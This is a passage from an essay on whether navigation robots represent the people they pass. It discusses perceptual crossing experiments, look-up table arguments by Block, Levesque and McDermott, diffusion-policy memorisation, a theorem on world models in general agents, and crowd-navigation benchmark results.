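The robot could also use its position in the corridor as memory. Suppose it moved close to the left wall while she was in view. A second later, the scans would still show it there, and training might teach it to stay near the wall until it has passed the pillar. Its position would then carry information about her, though the robot would be in the same state if a trolley had pushed it there. By Bechtel's standard, its position might even count as a stand-in for her, since the network uses it to steer. In that case, there would still be a representation of her, but it would be outside the network.

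Being a person is also a fairly abstract property relative to what the scanner measures. At shin height, a walker, a wheelchair user, a child on a scooter and someone in a long skirt look very different. They are alike mainly in that each may change direction for their own reasons.

A false belief is harder still. The woman who expects Robot B to pass on the left may not realise that a ladder now blocks that side. The scan contains her legs and the ladder, but nothing that corresponds to her expectation. Training could teach the robot to slow down near ladders, because people there often walk into its path. That would work for regular staff. But a visitor who has never met the robot doesn't expect it to pass on the left, and the robot's scan of her may look the same as its scans of staff until she does something different. To treat the two women differently before then, a robot would need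 to keep some information about what each has seen it do.

*Representation-hunger reconsidered* argues that cases like these can't settle the general debate, because whether thinking about absent and abstract things requires representations depends on whether simpler kinds of cognition require them. This is a fair reply to someone trying to prove from the pillar case that all minds represent, but it doesn't solve Robot B's problem. For the robot to act on the difference between the two afternoons, something has to preserve that difference, whether or not we call it a representation, and nothing in the network does.

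### Two people on a line

Van Gelder's loop suggests another possibility, that an encounter between two parties produces some of what we usually credit to one of them. Auvray, Lenay and Stewart (2009) studied this in *Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment*, using about the simplest meeting two people could have.

Ten pairs took part. The partners in each pair sat blindfolded in separate rooms, each with one hand on a mouse and a finger of the other hand on a small set of pins. The mouse moved a sensor left or right along a virtual 600-pixel line whose ends joined to form a loop. Whatever the sensor touched, the pins gave the same all-or-nothing signal.

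Each player could meet a fixed object, the partner, or a lure that copied the partner's movements exactly at a constant distance of 50 pixels. All three were four pixels wide. When the two players met, both felt it, but when a player touched the lure, only that player felt it. *Embodied Rationality Through Game Theoretic Glasses* compares meeting the partner to eye contact, and touching the lure to looking at someone who is looking away.

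The players knew that they might meet a fixed object, a moving object and each other. Nobody told them how the moving object was connected to their partner. Their task was to click whenever they judged that they had met the partner. Lenay and Stewart (2012), in *Minimalist approach to perceptual interactions*, sorted the clicks by what the player had touched in the preceding two seconds:

| | Partner | Moving lure | Fixed object |
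|---|---|---|---|
| Share of clicks | 66% | 23% | 11% |
| Share of touches | 52% | 15% | 33% |
| Clicks relative to touches | 1.26 | 1.51 | 0.33 |

Two-thirds of the clicks were right, but that alone does not show that the players could recognise each other, because they touched each other far more often than they touched the lures. Counting only moving things, about 78% of touches came from the partner (52 out of 67). A player who could not tell partner from lure, and clicked equally often after touching either, would therefore have been right 78% of the time. The real players were right 74% of the time (66 out of 89), so relative to touches, they were at least as likely to click on the lure as on the partner.

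Players met each other so often because of how they searched. They tended to reverse direction after touching something, to feel it again. When two players met, both reversed, so they kept meeting and stayed together. But when a player met a lure, only that player reversed, because the partner had felt nothing. The partner kept searching, and the lure moved along with them.

Lenay and Stewart call the stable back-and-forth an attractor, a pattern that a system tends to settle into. They write that "the individuals fail whereas the collective action succeeds". The exceptions fit this explanation. When the partner was going back and forth over a fixed object 50 pixels from the player, the lure went back and forth over the player, who was then likely to click on it.

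Individual judgement still played a part, since the players clicked much less readily on fixed objects. They were apparently looking for something they kept encountering but that didn't stay in one place. This is a sensible way to find a person, but the lure can also meet both criteria.

In a follow-up with twenty people, Lenay and Stewart gave each kind of object its own sound and afterwards asked the players which sound belonged to which kind of object. The players identified the partner correctly in 77.5% of sessions, and in 85% of the last ones. But they may only have noticed which of the two moving objects' sounds they heard more often. That would be a judgement about the interaction, but it would depend on labels the experimenters had supplied.

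### Small networks that find each other

The same behaviour can arise in agents far simpler than people. Di Paolo, Rohde and Iizuka (2007), in *Sensitivity to social contingency or stability of interaction*, put simulated agents on a similar line. Each had a neural network with at most five hidden units between its touch sensors and its motors. The researchers scored the agents by how close they stayed to each other, copied the best with small random changes, and repeated this over many generations.

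At first the agents evolved to stop at whatever they touched. This worked well only if they happened to meet each other first. Once the researchers added a short delay between touch and sensation, the agents began to move back and forth over things, as people had.

They learned to avoid the lure quickly but had trouble with the fixed object, which seems like the easier of the two. The reason is that two agents that keep reversing keep meeting in roughly the same place, so to each of them the other feels much like something fixed. The agents solved this by using how long a touch lasted. If an agent 4 units wide crosses a fixed object of the same width at speed $v$, the two overlap for a time of $8/v$. If a partner comes the other way at the same speed, they overlap for only

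$$\frac{8}{2v} = \frac{4}{v}$$

The partner therefore feels half as wide, but only while both agents keep moving in opposite directions. The agents thus produce together the cue that each one uses. The researchers could fool the agents with a small fixed object.

A second model was closer to a famous experiment with babies. Two-month-olds will interact with their mothers over a live video link, but they become distressed when the screen shows an earlier recording, although the mother's expressions are the same. Psychologists have inferred that a baby can detect whether somebody is responding to it. Di Paolo and colleagues evolved agents, with only ten units in each network, that stayed with a live partner and left a recorded one, though no part of the agent had to work out whether the partner was live. Two live agents stayed together despite noisy sensors because each corrected for the other's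 small timing errors. When the partner was a recording, nothing corrected the errors, so coordination broke down and the agent drifted off.

This shows that responding differently to a live partner and a recording is weak evidence of a special detector. It doesn't prove that babies tell the two apart in the same way, and Di Paolo and colleagues don't claim that it does. The result also wasn't a fluke of one network. In *The Dynamics of Social Interaction Among Evolved Model Agents*, Merritt, Severino and Izquierdo (2023) found 26 evolved circuits that performed consistently well, and traced the agents' ability to keep an interaction going to dynamics that never settle into equilibrium.

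### When players felt that somebody was there

There is little reason to say that the first human players or the simulated agents were aware of their partners. Froese, Iizuka and Ikegami (2014), in *Embodied social interaction constitutes social cognition in pairs of humans*, suspected that the human players showed little awareness because nobody had asked them to cooperate. They told 17 pairs that they were teams and should help each other. Each pair played fifteen one-minute rounds. Each player could click at most once per round, and nobody learned during the game whether a click had been right.

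The median player was right 92% of the time. This time the players could also tell the partner from the lure to some extent. They clicked after 1.17% of touches with the partner, 0.65% of those with the lure and 0.20% of those with the fixed object.

About 85% of touches with moving things were with the partner (28,996 out of 34,042), so a player who couldn't tell the two apart would have put about 85% of those clicks in the right place. The players got 91% right (338 out of 371), which suggests they had become better judges, but most of their success still came from the interaction.

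After each click, players rated how clearly they had experienced their partner, from 1 (no experience) to 4 (a clear experience). The average was 3.11 when both players clicked correctly in the same round and 2.75 when only one did. Wrong clicks averaged 2.89, so players who found their partner without being found felt the partner's presence no more clearly than players who were mistaken. Pairs who both succeeded had also taken turns more, with one staying still while the other moved. A later study, *The Feeling Is Mutual*, likewise found that clear experience of the partner was associated with mutual rather than one-sided recognition.

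Froese and colleagues conclude that interaction can be part of social awareness as well as a cause of it. The ratings don't establish this, because good turn-taking may have given each player better evidence that somebody was there, and each may then have become aware of the other separately.

One player's results are especially hard to reconcile with the stronger conclusion. This player took turns well and clicked eleven times, correctly each time, including nine times in rounds when the partner was also right. Yet after every click the player reported no experience of the partner at all. Froese and colleagues suggest that the player may have been emotionally detached. Whatever the reason, the two people coordinated skilfully while one reported no awareness of the other, much as TN walked down his corridor without reporting awareness of the obstacles in it.

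### Seeing what someone is about to do

The philosopher Shaun Gallagher argues that we perceive other people's intentions directly in what they do, especially when we are interacting with them. When the woman slows down, glances at a door and moves her bag to free a hand, a colleague can see that she is about to go in. Many psychologists think that people work out such intentions by applying a theory of how minds work, or by imagining themselves in the other person's place. Gallagher thinks we seldom need to do either, and that we start to theorise only when something puzzles us.

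This describes well how an ordinary encounter feels. But the experience of seeing something directly may still depend on a lot of unconscious processing, some of which may involve representations. For example, we see directly how far away a chair is, even though the brain has to work out the distance from indirect cues. So Gallagher's view removes one reason to think Robot B needs a theory of other minds, but it doesn't show that the robot could do without any stand-in for the woman.

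In *Social cognition, the Chinese Room, and the robot replies*, Gallagher (2012) later connected this debate with Searle's. He argues that discussions of social cognition and of AI have both gone wrong by assuming that the mind is internal. This assumption leads both to versions of the frame problem, the difficulty of finding the few facts that matter in a situation without checking all the others. Gallagher's solution appeals to the "background", Searle's term for the abilities and habits that are not themselves representations but that let our thoughts have the content they do.

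On this diagnosis, giving the man in the room a camera and wheels doesn't help much if everybody still expects to find the understanding inside him. He lacks a history of dealing with people. A colleague can see that the woman is heading for the kitchen without searching through facts about lunchtime. Robot B has never eaten lunch or waited for anyone, but its training may have given it a little of this know-how, perhaps about which doors people come out of, though only as far as it affects passing them.

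Some supporters of the interactive approach would exclude the robot for a different reason. In *Joint Perception of a Shared Object*, Deschamps, Lenay and colleagues (2016) adopt a definition under which social interaction needs at least two autonomous agents that jointly regulate their contact. A system is autonomous in this sense if its processes keep producing and sustaining it, as those of a living thing do. Robot B relies on other people for its battery and repairs, so by this definition the woman is not in a social interaction with it. Those who require the least representation may therefore require a kind of autonomy that is harder to build.

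### Coordination without awareness

Two pendulum clocks that hang from the same beam can synchronize, as Christiaan Huygens noticed in 1665. Each affects the other, and together they maintain a pattern that neither would produce alone, but neither is aware of the other. Coordination is a property of the pair, so it doesn't show that either member is aware of the other.

Critics make much the same objection to the first perceptual crossing experiment. The players spent so much time in contact with each other that a device clicking at random moments would have scored about as well. Deschamps and colleagues say these critics treat interaction as scaffolding, which helps people judge correctly while any awareness still lies in their individual judgements. They reply that a purely individual account makes it look like a coincidence that the cooperating players so often clicked within two seconds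 of each other. But two people who get the same evidence at the same time will often reach the same conclusion together, so the timing doesn't decide between the two accounts.

Saying that the awareness belongs to the pair would be a strange answer to the question of whether Robot B has noticed the woman, because she is half of the pair and is certainly aware of the robot.

The objection also affects how much credit a robot should get for a smooth encounter. Suppose Robot B and the woman widen the gap between them by 80 centimetres as they approach, and she contributes 50 of those. If she is reading her phone the next day, she contributes nothing, and is rather like the lure because she moves as a person does but doesn't respond. If the robot relied on her share, it will now pass much too close. Even if it makes up the missing 50 centimetres, it may only be following a rule about clearance.

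## Look-up tables and whether competence requires a model

Even a rule about clearance has to work something out from each scan, but in principle a robot could pass people well without doing so. Its engineers would list every possible series of scans, write a wheel command next to each, and program the robot to look up the series it has just scanned. If they copied the commands from Robot A, this table robot would give the woman the same metre of room. But it seems odd to say a list of stored commands is aware of her.

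### Every sensible conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block used such a table to argue against the idea that intelligence is just a capacity to behave sensibly. That idea grew out of Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

If the test lasts an hour, only a finite number of typed conversations can fit into it. A huge team of programmers picks out the ones in which the second party always replies sensibly, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and records them all. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. When the judge answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on.

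This machine can reply sensibly to anything, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". The intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers who thought of them. Block compares it to someone who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and whose play looks brilliant to anyone who doesn't know the method.

Block calls the resulting view psychologism. It holds that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it, so two systems could match in everything they do and would do while only one is intelligent. An intelligent system doesn't have to work as humans do. Block would call Martians with a different psychology from ours intelligent, as long as they weren't looking up every response.

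The argument extends to robots. If Martian eyes produced pictures made of black and white dots, a Martian could see only a finite number of series of pictures in a given time, and programmers could in principle list them. A laser scanner's possible readings are also finite, because it reports each distance to a limited number of digits.

The table would be too big to build. Block considers an estimate of $10^{1500}$ strings for an hour's conversation, more than the number of particles in the universe. But his argument only requires the machine to be logically possible. If intelligence simply *were* the capacity to respond sensibly, then even an imaginary machine with that capacity would have to be intelligent. Someone could amend the definition to exclude machines that need impossibly large searches, but they would be conceding Block's point, because the amended definition depends on how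 a machine works inside.

The table robot has mere sensitivity to the woman, since its commands vary with her. It is also as predictable as Robot A from Dennett's intentional stance, so on Dennett's view it seems to have the same beliefs about her. But it is an extreme version of the robot with twenty direct links. If an engineer changes one line of the table, only the robot's response to one series of scans changes. No single state in it produces several of its responses to her. If awareness requires such a state, Block's argument applies to awareness too, and perfect behaviour around people wouldn't be enough for it.

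### The Summation Room

The mere possibility of a look-up table gives us little reason to think real machines use one. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), Levesque argues that the table's size matters a great deal. He was responding to Searle, who had answered the systems reply by claiming that he could memorise the whole rule book and still understand no Chinese. Levesque points out that this depends on what the book contains. Since nobody knows what a book for Chinese would contain, he replaces it with one for a simpler task.

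A man who can't add sits in a room. People pass him lists of twenty numbers with ten digits each, and he has to pass back the sum. He uses Book A, which has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on to a depth of twenty. Nobody would say he is adding when he uses the first number to find the chapter, the second to find the section, and continues until he reaches a page with the answer.

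Book B is a pamphlet with four procedures:

1. Look up the sum of two single digits in a table with ten rows and ten columns.
2. Use that table to add a single digit to a three-digit number.
3. Repeat this to add up a column of twenty digits, plus anything carried over.
4. Work through the ten columns from right to left, writing down the last digit of each total and carrying the rest.

If the rightmost column comes to 87, for example, the man writes 7 and carries 8. He needn't know that the marks are numbers. Levesque argues that someone who has memorised Book B has still learned to add, since most of us learned addition in much the same way.

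Book A would need $10^{200}$ entries. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about $10^{100}$, so each atom would have to store $10^{100}$ entries. A partial table wouldn't help, because one with $10^{20}$ entries, which he considers about the limit of what anyone can build, would have a 1 in $10^{180}$ chance of containing a randomly chosen list.

Book B also contains a table, but a small one. Levesque considers versions with larger tables, including one that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, and thinks they still describe addition, only in a larger base. Book A differs in that it can't be extended. It is useless for a list of twenty-one numbers, while Book B needs perhaps one more page to handle lists of any length.

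Levesque concludes that nothing could produce these sums in practice without really adding, and that faking a long conversation in Chinese would be harder still. Block could accept the part about addition, because his claim is about what intelligence is, and a table that could never be built can still refute a definition. But such a table gives no reason to doubt the intelligence of a real machine that behaves well, and Levesque is concerned with what good behaviour is evidence for.

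### Could the table have a mind after all?

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, thinks Block dismissed the table too quickly. Suppose a program accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind and has her beliefs and intentions, leaving aside whether it feels anything. Programmers sometimes make a program faster by unrolling its loops, which means writing out a repeated step several times instead of telling the computer to repeat it. If this program only has to run for an hour, an automatic tool could unroll it completely into a gigantic tree of instructions of the form "if the judge types this, reply with that", which is Block's table.

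Every step of this process preserves what the program does. McDermott sees no plausible point at which the program would lose its mental states, so if the original had them, the table has them too. He suspects that the table seems stupid because people imagine a clerk who looks things up and understands nothing, and they compare a person with that clerk instead of with the whole machine.

McDermott also rejects Block's account of where the table came from. If a team of people wrote all the replies, the machine would just transmit their thoughts with a delay, so it wouldn't be a fair contestant in the test. Unrolling avoids this because no one has to think of the replies. He estimates that the tree would have about $10^{17{,}500}$ nodes, and that a table that controlled a robot for an hour would be many orders of magnitude larger.

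Engineers with unlimited storage could do the same to Robot A by running its detector and planner on every possible series of scans and keeping only the commands. In the early stages, the program still contains the list of people, and changing "3 metres" to "1 metre" in an entry changes everything the planner does with that entry. Later, the tool merges the detector with the planner so that scans lead straight to commands, and there is no longer an entry to change.

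So whatever happens to mental states in general, at some stage this program loses its representation of the woman, in the sense of a state that the rest of the system uses. Even if we couldn't say exactly when that happened, the representation could still have been lost. Removing a single grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, but if you keep removing grains, eventually there is no heap.

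McDermott counts a state of the table as a memory if it corresponds to a state of the original program that was that memory. He could reply that, by the same reasoning, the lines that correspond to "she is 3 metres ahead" together represent her there. But someone would need Robot A's program to work out which lines those are, because nothing in the table links them. McDermott's argument therefore better supports the claim that there is a good reason why the table behaves as though it had beliefs than the claim that it contains them.

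### How large a table would the corridor need?

Suppose that a simple scanner has 100 laser beams, reports each distance as one of 10 levels, and passes the last 5 scans to the robot. That makes 500 readings, so the number of possible inputs is

$$10^{100 \times 5} = 10^{500}$$

This is far more than Book A would need for its sums. A robot that handles scenes it has never encountered can't be storing a separate command for each input.

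Most of those inputs would never occur, though, because neighbouring beams usually hit the same wall and people don't jump from one end of the corridor to the other between scans. We could count scenes instead. Suppose five numbers describe a walker (two for position, two for velocity and one for the stage of her stride) and two describe the robot (its distance from the wall and its heading), each with 10 levels. One walker then gives $10^7$ scenes, and a table of that size would fit on a phone. Each extra walker multiplies the number by $10^5$, so four walkers give $10^{22}$, which is past Levesque's limit.

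A robot could use the phone-sized table only if something first worked out the walker's position from the scans, which is the job of Robot A's detector. A table that went straight from scans to commands would have to allow for noise. If 20 of the 100 beams in each scan gave readings near the boundary between two levels, noise could push each reading to either level. Five scans would contain 100 such readings, so the same scene could produce $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, different inputs.

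Robot B therefore can't be using a full table, but it doesn't follow that it represents people. The two-constant robot also handles all $10^{500}$ inputs, with one multiplication for its speed and another for its turn. Levesque's argument works because a sum has only one right answer, and any compact method that always finds it amounts to addition. But there are many acceptable ways to pass someone in a corridor, and some compact rules that do it fairly well refer only to surfaces.

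### Robots that replay what they were shown

A robot could also keep a small table and use the line *most similar* to its current input. There is evidence that some successful robots do something like this, although nobody designed them to.

A diffusion policy controls a robot arm by starting with a random series of movements and removing the noise in steps, guided by camera images. Engineers typically train one on 50 to 200 demonstrations, although the network may have over 100 million adjustable settings. They also train it for so long that it fits the demonstrations much better than new data, which usually makes a network perform badly. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked why these robots work so well anyway. They argue, both there and in a later version titled *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies*, that the network memorises the demonstrated movements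 and replays those that best fit the current image.

They trained an arm to grasp a cup, with one demonstration for each of 30 positions on a table and none in a square in the middle. To measure copying, they compared each new movement with the two closest demonstrations:

$$S = 1 - \frac{\text{distance from the new movement to the closest demonstration}}{\text{distance between the two closest demonstrations}}$$

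If the two demonstrations are 6 centimetres apart on average and the arm moves halfway between them, $S$ is 0.5. If it stays within 0.3 centimetres of one of them, $S$ is 0.95.

When the cup stood between two familiar positions, the arm closely followed one of the four nearest demonstrations. An arm that had learned the general relation between cups and movements should have blended demonstrations. The researchers then moved the cup through the untrained square and out of the fixed camera's view, added distracting objects, and replaced the view from that camera with pictures of a cat and a dog. The arm still performed one of its memorised movements. With strange images, it tended to repeat the same one or two, whether or not they suited the cup's position.

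He and colleagues then built an explicit table. Their program turns the camera images into a short list of numbers, finds the stored list that is most similar, and replays the movement that goes with it. They compared it with the diffusion policy and with a cruder table that matches images pixel by pixel. All three picked the right demonstration for familiar cup positions, but they did not grasp the cup equally often:

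| Method | Grasped the cup, familiar positions | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 100% | 2.65 seconds |
| Table with learned matching | 100% | 0.009 seconds |
| Table with pixel matching | 63% | 0.09 seconds |

The learned table also took up less than a hundredth of the memory, and it could flag images that resembled nothing in its store.

This is a good reason not to infer too much from a robot's skill. The arm followed a moving cup by switching between 30 recordings, but someone watching might conclude that it had worked out how cups and grasping are related. The researchers caution that they tested only small sets of demonstrations. In a toy problem, a network learning points on the outline of a star copied the examples when it had 20 of them, but learned the outline itself from 100,000. Robots trained on far more data may therefore generalise in a way that this arm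 did not.

A robot with a table may still represent something. The learned table did better than pixel matching, presumably because its short lists of numbers keep what matters about the image and leave out much of the rest. Suppose Robot B stored a few hundred encounters and matched new scans to them in this way. To choose well, the robot would have to place the woman in a long coat close to the woman in trousers, and a pillar far from both. The numbers used for matching might then represent her, even though every command came from a recording.

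People are harder to handle by replay than cups because they move by themselves. A robot that took 2.65 seconds over each decision would be too slow for a corridor where it meets the woman after 1.5 seconds. One that took 0.009 seconds could keep switching to a better recording as she changed direction, if it had a recording of someone moving in much the same way.

### Regulators as models

The table robot and the cup-grasping arm each have a single job, but several researchers have tried to prove that a sufficiently capable system must contain a model of its surroundings. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, who worked on control theory, published the "good regulator theorem". People usually take it to show that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system.

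*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) argues that Conant and Ashby's theorem shows much less. Under several strong assumptions, a regulator that keeps its surroundings as predictable as possible must always respond to the same state with the same action. Conant and Ashby interpret this fixed pairing of states with actions as the model. But the pairing could assign the same action to every state, so a robot that stays parked whatever it scans would count as a model of the corridor.

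Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove a more informative result. Their environment has a finite number of states. For each state, action and possible next state, there is a fixed probability $p$ that the action leads to that next state. The agent can observe the state fully, has at least two actions, and can eventually get from any state to any other. A "world model" is a set of estimates of these probabilities whose errors stay within some bound.

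The agent takes goals as well as observations. A simple goal is to be in one of a given set of states, or to take a certain action in one of them, either now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form a sequence, whose depth is the number of goals in it. For example, "Wait until she has passed, then go to accounts, then return to the charger" has a depth of 3. Goals can also be alternatives, in which case the agent needs to achieve only one.

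The theorem assumes that the agent is reasonably good at every goal up to some depth $n$. Its failure rate $\delta$ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 achieves it with a probability of at least $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$. For any such agent with $n$ above 1, one can calculate an estimate $\hat{p}$ of each probability from its choices alone, and the error is limited by

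$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{n-1} \cdot \frac{p(1-p)}{1-\delta}}$$

Suppose that when the robot slows down, the woman steps aside half the time, so the true probability is 0.5. With a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 2, the error bound is $\sqrt{0.5/0.9}$, or about 0.75. That bound is useless, since a guess of 0.5 can never be wrong by more than 0.5. At a depth of 51, the bound falls to $\sqrt{0.5/45}$, or about 0.11. Even a poor agent reveals a lot if it can pursue long enough sequences. With a failure rate of 0.9 and a depth of 501, the bound is 0.1.

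The error bound can be too loose to tell us much about rare events. If one person in a hundred turns back for something they forgot, the bound at a depth of 51 and a failure rate of 0.1 is about 0.021. That is about twice the probability, so an agent this capable could behave as though nobody ever turned back. Some of the most important events for a robot among people may be this rare.

#### How to get the model out

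The method is to offer the agent a series of bets. Suppose we want to know how often the woman steps aside when the robot slows. We give the robot a goal with two alternatives. In one, she steps aside at most $r$ times in the next 10 encounters in which it slows. In the other, she does so more than $r$ times. The robot has to choose between them with its first action, for example by turning left for "at most" and right for "more than".

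If she steps aside with probability 0.7, the chance that she does so at most 6 times is 0.35, so a good robot bets on "more than 6". The chance that she does so at most 7 times is 0.62, so it bets on "at most 7". As we raise $r$ from 0 to 10, the robot's first turn therefore switches from right to left between 6 and 7. From this switch we can infer that the probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 encounters, the range would narrow to about 0.69 to 0.70. A less reliable robot might switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise.

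Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. Even so, the recovered probabilities were accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

The theorem also assumes that the agent can observe everything, which fails in a real corridor because a scan doesn't show who is behind a pillar. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that observe only part of their environment, and to agents that choose at random. Random agents need a failure rate below one half. An agent that chose between the two bets by tossing a coin would win half the time whatever the true probability was. It would therefore do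 at least half as well as the best possible agent, but its choices would reveal nothing about that probability. The bound is also looser for random agents. In the example with a probability of 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 51, it rises from 0.11 to about 0.19. But Cifuentes also proves that an agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed.

### A robot that only dodges

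The theorem doesn't apply to every capable machine. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent's goals must all be achieved immediately after its first action, its choices put no useful limits on what the probabilities could be, even if the agent is perfect.

A robot doesn't need to know the probability of each outcome, because it only has to pick the best action. Suppose turning left is more likely than turning right to leave a clear gap at the next moment. A robot whose goal is a clear gap turns left whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1, so nobody can recover them from its choice.

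A robot that only dodges may not need a model of people. If Robot B's engineers had scored each command only by whether the robot was clear of obstacles a moment later, the task would not have required it to predict how people move. Training by trial and error over whole encounters would reward more foresight, because a robot that slows down early collides less often later. But Robot B would still have one fixed purpose. It can't accept the goal of making the woman step aside exactly seven times, so the main theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem doesn't apply to Brooks's office robots either, since each had only a few built-in activities.

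This doesn't show that Robot B has no model of how people move, because a task can produce a model without strictly requiring one. Some evidence suggests, though, that trained robots make little use of information that their task seldom requires. In *Present but Not Remembered*, Liao and Cao (2026) studied three models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. All three receive earlier images along with the current one, but the information they kept from the earlier images almost entirely duplicated what the current image showed. In one model, past information had a significantly larger influence on the movements only when the researchers blacked out the current image completely, although another model used past information routinely.

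Liao and Cao suggest that the demonstrations explain this, because a skilled operator's next movement depends almost entirely on the present scene. In the corridor, a robot that ignored earlier scans would have trouble telling whether the woman was walking towards it or standing still, because a single scan measures distance but not speed. If Robot B gives approaching walkers more room than people standing still, it must be using more than the latest scan.

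### In the choices or in the machine?

Suppose a future corridor robot can pursue many complicated goals, so that the theorem does apply. Its choices would then contain enough information to reconstruct how the woman tends to behave, but this may not mean that the robot has a model of her in its head.

But the method uses only the robot's choices. Imagine copying those choices into a table that lists a first action for every situation and every goal. A robot using the table would accept the same bets and switch at the same points, so we would recover the same probabilities. The theorem holds for any agent, however it works inside. This is a strength, but it also means we can't use the theorem to distinguish a robot that predicts the woman from one that looks up its answers. The robot's policy carries information about how often she steps aside, as a tree's rings carry information about its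 age, but it doesn't follow that any internal state represents that information. Richens and colleagues note that they have not shown that an agent uses the model, for instance to plan, or what it knows about its environment.

The phrase "world model" is part of the trouble. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, observes that its meaning is still ambiguous and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a world model. In that sense, the theorem is about a model that an observer can extract, which need not be a stand-in that the robot itself uses.

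Levesque's point about size narrows the gap between the two. Take the small world from the experiment, with 20 states and 5 actions. There are 100 pairs of a state and an action, and a simple goal can pick out any set of them, which gives $2^{100}$ sets. With three possible time limits (now, next and eventually), the number of goals with just two steps is

$$(3 \times 2^{100})^2 \approx 10^{61}$$

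No physical machine could store a separate answer for each goal. But there are at most $20 \times 5 \times 20 = 2{,}000$ transition probabilities, and an agent that stored them could plan for any of the goals. A real agent that was good at all the goals would need some compact method, and storing the probabilities is an obvious one. This is a reason to expect such an agent to contain a model, but other compact methods might exist, and only examining the agent could settle which it used.

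Even if the robot contains a model, the model might not be about people. It describes how the states of the environment change, and those states could be just distances to surfaces, which a robot with many goals about clearance would need to predict. If its goals included following Maria, waiting for her at the lift and keeping out of her way while ignoring trolleys, it would have to respond to differences between her and a trolley and predict what each would do next. It still wouldn't need to represent her beliefs, except where they affected whether it achieved its goals.

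## What robots that move among people show

Van Der Meer and colleagues tested both kinds of robot in the same simulated crowds. They compared JESSI, their hybrid system with an internal stage that estimates where people are, with networks that have no such stage. This is fairly close to comparing Robot A with Robot B.

### How JESSI finds people

In the simulator, JESSI receives its last five laser scans, each with 100 beams. For every beam, the input gives the distance and direction of whatever the beam hit and how long ago the robot took the reading. The first half of the network, the perception module, groups the beams into 60 sectors around the robot and looks for patterns across the five scans. It then outputs ten estimates, each with a position, a velocity, the uncertainty of both, and a confidence that the estimate corresponds to a real person. If only two people are nearby, eight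 of the ten should have a confidence near zero.

The policy then combines the estimates, giving more weight to those with higher confidence. It also receives the robot's goal and a processed version of the latest scan, so it doesn't depend entirely on the perception module. A separate safeguard limits the available speeds so the robot won't hit any surface in that scan on its next move.

The perception module spends about 20 hours learning to match the true positions and velocities of simulated pedestrians. The system then trains for ten minutes by imitation and seven hours by trial and error. In the main version, the trial-and-error stage also adjusts the perception module, so the module may come to focus on the people who matter most for steering.

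JESSI's estimates seem to represent people about as well as Robot A's list does. They carry information about people, the policy receives them, and they can be wrong. But JESSI doesn't track people between detections, so it doesn't identify the woman as the same person from one moment to the next. We also don't know how heavily the policy relies on the estimates, since it could get much of what it needs from the scan. To find out, someone would have to change the estimates without changing the scan.

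### Against networks with no such stage

The plain network in the comparison turns the same stack of scans directly into commands. Van Der Meer and colleagues also tested a version of it with JESSI's safeguard. The tests covered nine kinds of scene, such as doorways and oncoming crowds, with up to ten people and five obstacles.

| Result | JESSI | Plain network | Plain network with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
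| Reached the goal | 94.2% | 86.3% | 92.9% |
| Hit a person | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Hit an obstacle | 1.8% | 12.6% | 1.5% |
| Ran out of time | 4.0% | 0.9% | 5.4% |
| Share of path over 0.5 metres from everyone | 90.1% | 87.6% | 85.0% |

Most of JESSI's advantage in reaching the goal has nothing to do with people. The plain network failed mainly by hitting obstacles, and the safeguard, which contains no information about people, cut JESSI's lead from 7.9 percentage points to 1.3.

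The collisions with people are too rare to rank the designs. A rate of 0.2% is two runs in a thousand, and another version of JESSI, whose perception module learned only from the true positions, hit people in 0.3% of runs. The rates were also low partly because the simulated pedestrians, which couldn't see the robot during training, could see it in the tests and steered around it. None of the ten systems hit a person in more than 1.1% of runs. One of them, a classic planner called the dynamic window approach, chooses speeds by clearance and direction to the goal, and treats people like any other surface. It hit nobody, but it ran out of time in 32.1% of runs.

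Distance from people is better evidence for the inner stage. Van Der Meer and colleagues conclude that estimating people's positions seems to improve social behaviour. In a second set of tests, with more open space, JESSI's lead over the safeguarded network grew to 9 points (89.7% against 80.7%). But in the first tests, the other two versions of JESSI kept their distance for 88.2% and 87.9% of the path, barely more than the plain network's 87.6%. JESSI also has a more elaborate architecture and much more preparatory training than the plain networks. No version had those advantages without the training on people's positions, so we can't tell how much that training contributed.

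### When the detector misses someone

The second set of tests included two older learned planners, SARL and CADRL, which plan using only people's positions and velocities. Because neither can handle ordinary obstacles, the researchers modelled every obstacle as a person standing still. They gave both planners the output of JESSI's perception module, keeping only detections with a confidence above 0.5.

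SARL hit these motionless figures in 20.0% of runs, CADRL in 36.3%, the plain network in 1.0%, and JESSI in none. The perception module sometimes failed to detect people who stood still, and SARL and CADRL had no other information about the people it missed. JESSI used the same kind of module but also had the scan.

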